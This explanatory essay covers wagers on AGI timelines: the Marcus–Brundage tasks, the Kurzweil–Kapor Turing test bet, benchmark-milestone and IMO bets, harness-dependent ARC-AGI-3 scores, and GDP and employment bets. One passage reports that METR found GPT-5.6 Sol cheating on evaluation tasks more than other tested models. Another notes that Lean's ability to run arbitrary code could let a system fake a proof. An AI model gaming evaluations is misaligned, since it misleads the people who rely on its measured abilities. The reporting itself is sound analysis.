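The most relevant evidence from 2026 is in mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures, and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. That is a tiny fraction of what the bet allows. But Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, also argues that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. A judge who agreed with him could accept every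 one of the machine's proofs and still deny that it had shifted a paradigm. (The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science.)

Two further clauses apply to all ten decisions. Under the first, a task counts if it was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no company tried it. Unlike the invented office-jobs trial, the bet therefore doesn't depend on anyone running a test by the deadline, but judges may have to decide whether a machine could have written a screenplay when nobody had asked one to.

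The other clause, on generality, rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task. The judges may rule on how general the successful systems are. They can consult anyone and take months to decide the bet. With nearly fifteen months left, the evidence favours Brundage on several of the easier tasks, but the outcome will probably depend on the prize-calibre ones, where the judges have the most freedom.

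### Amending the mathematics task

The last task was originally to convert "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into a form suitable for symbolic verification, in which software checks every step. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, framed the task, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, objected to its structure.

A published proof usually relies on other published results, and mathematicians have put only part of their subject into formal libraries. A machine might understand a ten-page paper perfectly and still have to formalise thousands of pages of background before software could check the proof. After Litt and Davis discussed this problem, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task to proofs that rely only on theorems and definitions already in the libraries, or that a reader could trace back to them through at most N additional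 pages. They left N to be announced. The machine must convert twenty such papers, from different areas of mathematics, without getting any wrong.

The amendment makes the material fairer but sets a very high standard. A system that handled 95% of such papers correctly would have a 36% chance of a perfect score (0.95²⁰). Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that AI would manage the original task before 2030, so they may have been assuming a more lenient test.

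Software removes most of the judges' discretion here, but they must still decide whether the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper. They must also decide whether a different valid proof would count, a question a reader asked about one of Marcus's earlier challenges. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a proposal for another wager, points out that the most popular proof checker, Lean, lets users run arbitrary code while it processes a proof. A judge would be wise to check suspicious successes in a second program.

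In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt himself judges the quality of the papers. He gave odds of 3:1, which implied a 75% chance that he would win. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

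### Kurzweil and Kapor's Turing test

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor took much more care over procedure in their 2002 bet, the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for long-term wagers. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists stakes of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

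Kurzweil thought the Turing test was a good measure of general intelligence because a judge can move freely between current events, personal history and feelings. He argued that no set of simple tricks could pass a properly designed version. Kapor agreed that the test was demanding, but thought a machine without a body could not pass it. He argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, so a machine could not learn it from books and a smart judge could expose the gap.

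*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the full rules, which begin with forming a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each join it or send a representative, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the foundation appoints someone with a middle-ground position. The committee then picks three judges and three human "foils", who are unknown to the judges and compete against the computer.

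In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews, and a full session has at least three trials. The candidates may lie about their lives. Afterwards the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

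A computer could convince all three judges and still fail the second condition because two of the foils seemed more human. If it imitated a human so perfectly that the judges could only rank it and the three foils at random, it would meet the ranking condition in 9 trials out of 16, or 56%. The rules do not specify how many trials in a session the computer has to pass. On the ranking alone, such a machine would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials but only an 18% chance of passing all three, so the committee could decide the bet by choosing how many are required.

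The rules also require the judges, foils and committee members to be humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. Read strictly, this might now exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work. But the two men can amend any rules that prove inconsistent, contrary to Turing's intent, unfair or infeasible, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable.

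The UC San Diego experiments by Jones and Bergen are the best evidence so far on whether a machine might pass the test in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that GPT-4.5's success rate fell from 73% to 36% when the researchers did not tell it to play a particular character. It also reports that they repeated the five-minute test at fifteen minutes, which is still only an eighth of the time the bet's judges will have with each candidate. Undergraduate interrogators did slightly better than strangers recruited online, possibly because they could ask about shared experiences and campus life, and a committee could choose judges and foils with that in mind.

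The results count somewhat against Kapor's argument about books, since a model trained largely on text imitated people well enough to fool many of them. They also cast doubt on Kurzweil's claim about tricks. Bergen said that the models won by making human-like mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, noted that the models were coached to play a slangy, introverted young person, and thought that few people should take the test seriously. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* defended the test as deliberately biased against the machine, arguing that passing demands more than intelligence and so should leave no doubt. This defence is stronger for a two-hour test with determined judges than for a five-minute test with undergraduates, but it also means that a machine could fail the bet's test and still be generally intelligent.

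The bet appears to be still open, with no official session held and no concession from either man. When contest organisers announced in June 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil declined to claim victory, according to Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported the following month that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

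Forecasters lean towards Ray Kurzweil winning his bet with Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, stood at 85% in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, stood at 60% in July 2025.

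### Two offers to Elon Musk

Marcus had tried to arrange a bigger bet long before his bet with Brundage. In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and, with Davis, drew up five tests, three of which a machine would have to pass. Four of the tests (films, novels, code and proofs) later went into the Brundage bet. The fifth required a machine to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

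The entrepreneur and writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, bringing it to $200,000, and other experts soon raised it to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) added that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. In an article for Duke CE, a business-education company, Wadhwa described it as an even-money bet and complained that Musk had not accepted.

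In hindsight, Musk passed up generous terms. He could have won even if AI could not cook or produce work at the level of a Pulitzer or a Nobel. His deadline would also have been two years later than that of Brundage, who later accepted much harder conditions at 10:1 odds. By January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of Marcus's proposed tasks, apparently the same five, before 2030.

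The second offer was larger and much vaguer. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered a bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million, as Marcus told Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus interpreted Musk's guess as a prediction that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can. He explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he and Hankejh would only have to find one such piece of work that AI could not do to win. He admitted that in Musk's place he would not take the bet either.

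That would have been an easy win at the end of 2025, because GPT-5 couldn't store long-term memories and so couldn't learn a job over several months. But the offer had no list of tasks and no judge. A commenter on one of Marcus's posts warned that he would need an objective benchmark, because by the deadline reasonable people might be arguing that AGI had arrived.

No report of either offer mentions a reply from Musk. *The Wall Street Journal* asked his staff about the $10 million bet and got no response. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should either accept the first bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches. His silence is weak evidence that they were hunches, since a billionaire has little to gain from $500,000 and may not want to give a critic publicity.

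### Appointing judges and limiting their discretion

Bettors should name the judges and a substitute for each when they sign, before either side knows who will be losing. Marcus and Brundage left their panel to be chosen by mutual agreement, with no provision for a failure to agree. By late 2027, each may have a good idea of which candidates would favour him. Kurzweil and Kapor's method is safer because an outside body can fill a vacancy on the panel.

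Judges should have no money on the result and, if possible, no reputation at stake. The second condition excludes many of the obvious experts, who have been predicting AGI in public for years. Litt has a stake in the bet he is judging and seems ready to rule against himself, but the arrangement depends on Besiroglu trusting him, and strangers would need better protection.

It also helps to separate the factual questions from those of taste. Marcus and Brundage's legal task could have read like this:

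In January 2028 the bettors will draw twenty legal disputes at random. An AI system available on 31 December 2027 will write one brief for each, with no second attempts. A law librarian will check the citations, and a single invented case fails the task. Three retired judges will rank each brief against two that lawyers have written for the same side, without knowing who wrote which. The system passes if at least two judges rank its brief above last in ten or more disputes. The bettors will share the cost.

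The test takes place after the deadline, on a system that existed before the deadline, so the judges don't have to rule on hypothetical performances. The draw and the single attempt prevent cherry-picking. If the judges could not tell the machine's briefs from the lawyers', the machine would fail the ranking less than 5% of the time, whereas an equally good imitator would fail Kurzweil and Kapor's ranking in 44% of trials.

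Judges still need some discretion, because tests can contain mistakes like the wrong answers in MMLU's virology section. A bet's terms could let judges repair a faulty test but not change the pass mark. The judges could also practise by grading this year's systems and publishing their reasons. If they disagree about whether a brief written in 2026 is persuasive, the bettors still have time to rewrite the clause.

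## Benchmark scores and other technical milestones

Bettors can avoid most of the work of choosing judges by betting on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. AI companies usually publish scores on the main benchmarks when they release a model, so the result is public and seldom needs a panel to decide it. Benchmark bets can also be settled sooner. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 may wait years to learn who was right, but they probably also disagree about what AI will do by next year and can bet on that now.

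A technical milestone helps settle a disagreement about AGI only if reaching it depends on whatever the two sides disagree about. Chess seemed to require general intelligence in 1968, but it turned out to be a poor test of it. Several people who have bet on AI milestones since then have also found that they picked a poor test.

### Seven milestones by 2026 or 2030

In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk, estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The writer urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on such risks, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this claim was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more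 than one of them would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

| Milestone | What had to happen | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Over 80% in every one of the 57 subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need little insight |
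| APPS, competition-level programming | Over 80% on the first answer, passing every test | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal on problems the AI had not seen | Perhaps easier than he had been led to think |
| Training run | 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Likely if computing power kept growing at its usual rate |
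| Household robot | Washes and stacks dishes without breakages, at close to human speed | Still too hard |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose it but still thought it worth taking.

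The condition was harder on them than it looked, because their opponents needed only the two easiest milestones of the seven. Suppose each milestone had a 30% chance of happening by 2026, independently of the others. The chance of at most one would be

0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ = 33%,

so Barnett and Besiroglu would probably lose an even-money bet even though every milestone on the list was unlikely. (Progress on one benchmark tends to come with progress on others, which would probably improve their chances a little.)

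Later in 2022, a new model did far better on MATH than any before it, and Barnett downloaded the dataset to look at the problems himself. He had relied on other people's descriptions of them as difficult competition mathematics, but many were routine and some were simple enough for the website Wolfram Alpha to solve. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. Barnett lowered his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which are also the break-even points of the two bets.

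By November he thought he would probably lose. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that his timelines had been too long. He also admitted that he had not thought carefully about the milestones, and had not realised that, on existing trends, he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. The computing power used in the largest training runs, for example, had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate would mean seven doublings, a 128-fold increase.

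Like Barnett, Alexander Wei, now at OpenAI, underestimated progress on MATH. As a doctoral student in 2021, he predicted that the best score in July 2025 would be 30%, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled this forecast that month when he announced a much more impressive result, OpenAI's gold-medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reproduces his post.

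Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December. Both paid, although neither deadline was close. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, which does not guarantee 80% in every subject. Waiting would almost certainly not have changed the outcome of the 2026 bet, because by the end of 2025 leading models had passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The robot and self-driving car milestones had still not been met three years after the offer.

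### From high scores to a transformed economy

Readers objected from the start that someone could agree with the post Barnett and Besiroglu were answering and still sensibly refuse the 2030 bet. The post's author had claimed a probability of a little over 30%, but the odds made the bet worth taking only for someone who saw at least a 75% chance of two or more milestones being met. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the author should consider them far more likely than AGI. He added that the even-money bet on 2026 did challenge the post, whose author had written that big changes would be obvious within three years.

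The reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose a reader gives dangerous AI by 2030 a 30% chance and is sure that at least two of the milestones would come with it. For her overall probability of at least two milestones to reach 75%, she must also give them a 64% chance without dangerous AI (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75). The 64% depends mostly on how easy she thinks the benchmarks are, which was not what the two sides were arguing about.

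Other readers made nearly the opposite complaint, that anyone who offered even money on such feats by 2026 must have short timelines himself. Barnett answered that there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He said AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and each time somebody had invented a harder one. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because they were neutral. People who expect AI to improve itself suddenly, with almost no economic effect beforehand, can agree with people who expect a gradual economic transformation that high scores will come first. But because both groups expect high scores well before AGI, those scores are weak evidence of how far away AGI is.

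After Barnett conceded, a commenter told him he should now accept the claim he had bet against. He declined, saying it depended on the meaning of AGI. His median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. He thought regulation or war could long prevent impressive software from changing the world.

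This answer works better for the economy than for danger, which was the subject of the original post. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), Barnett himself thought that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before it could push world economic growth above 30% a year. He has also bet on economic growth, which is a closer test of the transformation he had in mind.

AGI might also arrive before some of the milestones are reached. One commenter imagined an AGI that had become dictator of every country on earth and still could not wash dishes. The fire-alarm post's author, who had since retracted it, replied that only MMLU and APPS seemed likely to be reached in the future the post described, and that the two mathematics milestones were also plausible. A robot's failure to wash dishes would therefore be no reassurance about the danger the author feared.

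The pace of progress also depends on companies' decisions. A reader who was willing to take the 2030 bet wanted it to be void if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. When another reader later asked whether OpenAI had done that by spending months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, the first reader wasn't sure.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, tried harder to connect their milestone to a larger disagreement. Christiano expected AI to transform the world fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. In November 2021 they looked for a milestone that would come well before either outcome and on which their predictions differed. The only clean example they found was AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve three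 hard problems in four and a half hours on each of two days. About 8% of contestants win gold.

Christiano published their positions in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The event was that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of an existing competition for machines called the IMO Grand Challenge. He gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most years. (Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.)

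Neither man expected an AI to win gold; Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. They staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit (log₂ 2), because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

Christiano also said in advance what he would conclude if he lost. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. Barnett and Besiroglu had published nothing like this with their offer, so after they lost, they and their readers argued about what the loss meant. But Christiano admitted that his bet mostly tested his intuition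 about a field he had never worked in.

The short version of the condition left many details unspecified. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted much longer terms in a comment on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The software and the hardware it ran on had to exist before the contest, and nobody could adjust the software after seeing the problems. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

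The deadline remained ambiguous because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which might let an AI finished in December try July's problems. Christiano said he would have given that version a 10% chance. Traders on Manifold had also argued over whether a new model could win by solving an old Olympiad's problems, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest still counted.

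Google DeepMind's systems came close to a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving four of the six problems and scoring 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Gemini model had solved five problems in ordinary language within the time limit. It scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers but did not check the system or how DeepMind had run it.

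OpenAI had claimed the same score two days earlier, after three former medallists graded its model's answers. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a statement by Wei that the model had worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or the internet. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too readily. He argued that a team of students who might miss a bronze medal could reach gold if they had several days for each problem, or if their leader submitted only the best of six answers and quietly withdrew when none was good enough.

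Christiano confirmed that the condition had been met, and the Manifold market paid out to those who had bet on a gold medal. Yudkowsky therefore won his bit. Neither company's model solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics question, so Christiano's more confident prediction was correct. By his own plan, he should have changed his views on AI in general, but by less than his headline figures suggested.

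Christiano should arguably have been more surprised by how the machines won than by the medal itself. He had mainly worried that a conventional theorem-proving program, something closer to brute force, would get lucky with an easy set of problems, but both winners were language models, more general systems that wrote ordinary proofs. Levy's opponents had seen the reverse, hoping for an intelligent program and getting brute force. Either kind of system counted equally under the terms of Christiano's bet. After the result, one reader of the original post wrote that they had lost track of the views that had produced the disagreement.

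A small change in the prediction's wording would have reversed the outcome. The original Grand Challenge required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest, but Yudkowsky refused to include that rule in his prediction. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required only that some outsiders could use the model before the contest, and it still resolved "no" for the same Olympiad.

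### One model with several scores

A contract written in 2022 could name just a benchmark and a percentage. By 2026, the same model could get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on its harness, the software around it.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, both published on the day of its launch. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The run with the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". A bet on a score of 90% by the end of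 2026 would now be in dispute if it had not named a harness.

ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, which also allows fair comparisons between companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that tests should use the settings the company's customers use. Those settings had raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A bet on what buyers can do with a model should probably use the company's settings, and a bet on the rate of progress should use whichever harness produced the older scores.

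In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that it, like many other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. TNW also describes how OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A bet that relied on "OpenAI's published score" might therefore have had a different result depending on when someone checked the post.

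Astra's result also weakened a supposed link between the benchmark and AGI. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing more moves than people to work out a new game. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

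How cheating is scored can affect a result even more than the harness does. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A bet that the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week would lose under the usual rule and win under either of the others. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so the bettors could not simply defer to it.

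A benchmark's owner can also change the tasks. When METR moved to a new version of its task suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-5's horizon went from under two and a half hours to more than three and a half, enough to change the outcome of a bet on whether it would reach three.

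Some benchmark tasks are faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, so a system that wrote only correct programs could conceivably score as low as 84%. The tests in APPS had the opposite fault and accepted incorrect programs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Any open bet on the benchmark would have needed a clause saying how to settle it in that case.

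### Drafting a benchmark bet

A bet on a benchmark score should specify:

- the version of the benchmark and the exact set of tasks, with a rule for tasks that later prove faulty
- the harness, and whose run of it counts if two organisations publish different scores
- the tools the model may use, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or the internet (Barnett and Besiroglu banned calculators from MATH, and a reader objected that a real AGI would have one)
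- the most that a run may cost, how long it may take and how many attempts the model gets
- how anyone will show that the tasks were not in the training data, and whether an attempt that exploits a loophole counts as a failure or disappears from the total
- what happens if the owner withdraws the benchmark or nobody tests the model: the bettors could name a successor, pay for a run themselves or return the stakes. Barnett realised in 2022 that he might still win if people stopped publishing scores on his benchmarks, and METR warns that it may skip some models entirely.

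## Economic statistics as the test

AI systems have passed one benchmark after another without transforming the economy. People who disagree mainly about AI's economic effects can bet on published government statistics for output, jobs or wages without defining AGI.

A bet on economic statistics doesn't need a specially organised test, and neither side produces the result. Unlike an announcement of AGI, which OpenAI can choose to make, GDP figures come from the US government. The writer Freddie deBoer made this argument when he offered a bet in February 2026, and *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes his reasons. DeBoer called economic terms "more-or-less objective and measurable" and complained that people can endlessly change what counts as meeting a fuzzy term such as AGI. He argued that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, effects such as widespread job losses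 or a jump in productivity should appear in the figures. That is true only if the effects reach the statistics before the bet's deadline.

### Fifteen per cent growth in one year

The most carefully drafted bet of this kind is the one on US growth from August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the full terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Benjamin Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each on the same side, against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. Formally these are three separate bets at 4:1, so nobody has to cover a teammate who fails to pay.

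The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head is 15% higher than a year earlier in any quarter up to the end of 2033. GDP per head grew by roughly 2% a year over the 20th century, according to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, and at that rate a 15% rise takes about seven years. AI could transform the economy without growth reaching the 15% threshold. If growth ran at a steady 10% a year from 2027 to 2033, output per head would nearly double, and Moll and Ho would still win the bet.

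Most of the clauses prevent some particular way in which the figures could mislead. The bettors chose one quarterly series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, so that nobody can later pick a more favourable measure. They also ruled out growth that only reverses a slump. In the second quarter of 2021, US output was about 12% higher than a year earlier, mainly because the pandemic had shut much of the economy in the spring of 2020. Under the terms, each quarter has to beat the highest quarter recorded up to one year before it. These invented figures show the difference:

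| Quarter | Real GDP per head | Change on a year earlier | Change on the peak up to a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 Q4 | 100 | | |
| 2030 Q4 | 80 | −20% | −20% |
| 2031 Q4 | 96 | +20% | −4% |
| 2032 Q4 | 103 | +7% | +3% |
| 2033 Q4 | 120 | +17% | +17% |

A bet on ordinary annual growth would pay MacAskill's side in 2031, when people would still be poorer than in 2029. Under the actual terms, his side would not win until the last quarter of 2033.

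Another clause limits the population to human beings. If official statistics began to count AI systems as people, growth in output per head could almost vanish. For example, if output rose 20% and 60 million AI systems were added to a population of 340 million, output per head would rise only 2%. Statisticians are unlikely to make this change by 2033, but adding the clause did no harm. MacAskill proposed it on 15 August, the same day that Moll proposed the peak rule, and each was closing a gap that could have made him lose the bet.

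The bettors also had to decide which version of the figures counts, because BEA publishes three successive estimates for each quarter and then revises them for years. The bet settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, except that if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third estimate. Without that exception, a first estimate of 15.1% could cost Moll and Ho $240,000 even if the next estimate was 14.9%.

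Revisions published after the bet has settled cannot change the result. This means no one has to return money years later, but the outcome can depend on when a revision is published. On a literal reading, MacAskill's side would win if a release in 2032 raised an earlier quarter's growth to 16%. The same revision in 2035 would come too late, because the other side wins if no quarter has qualified when BEA first publishes its figure for the end of 2033.

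If BEA stops publishing the series or the result is disputed, a neutral arbiter will decide. Like Marcus and Brundage, the parties have left the choice of arbiter for later.

The bet uses real GDP, which BEA adjusts for inflation, so rising prices alone cannot produce a win. The stakes are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices. If prices rose by 25% before the bet settled and MacAskill lost, he would owe Moll $12,500. Indexing preserves what the money can buy, but not how much a winner would value it in a far richer world.

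### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

DeBoer made the offer to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer wrote that he would take extreme claims about AI seriously when people could show him the effects now. He thought the safest assumption was always that "tomorrow will be mostly like today". He offered to bet $5,000, with payment on 14 February 2029. A reader copied the passage containing this offer into a discussion on Astral Codex Ten. It gives no odds, so deBoer presumably meant even money.

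DeBoer would win if all 17 conditions below were true on that day, and lose otherwise. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces his wording. The estimates come from a separate Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following*, as it stood in April 2026.

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| No single occupational category has lost 50% or more of its jobs | 71% |
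| Labour productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three years | 78% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
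| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
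| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| The real median wage in computing and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |

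Many readers thought the limits absurdly wide, since unemployment could reach 17% and deBoer would still win. He defended the 18% figure in a comment under Kling's post. He wrote that AI's promoters had been predicting it would very soon put many people out of work, and that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He said he had found it difficult to set thresholds that some other catastrophe would not breach.

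This is a good defence of the limit on unemployment, because a limit of 12% would have lost deBoer the same bet in the spring of 2020. But it doesn't explain the upper limit on GDP. A pandemic wouldn't make an economy 35% larger in three years, which would take growth of more than 10% a year. One trader on Manifold complained that deBoer would win even if growth fell just short of this, though such growth would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI.

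The condition on occupations has the opposite problem, because it might fail in a fairly normal economy. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include it, since some tiny sub-category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one, for the same reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer did not specify which he meant. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them would halve is

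1 − 0.999²³ = 2% for 23 major groups, and

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ = 55% for 800 detailed occupations.

One trader suggested that interpreters and translators, a detailed occupation, were already very vulnerable. Changes in the classification could also decide the bet, because moving workers out of a category could halve it without anybody losing a job. Another trader pointed out that BLS had expected employment in healthcare support to grow by 23% from 2014 to 2024, but that it grew by 88%. Part of that growth came from a revision that moved personal care aides into the group.

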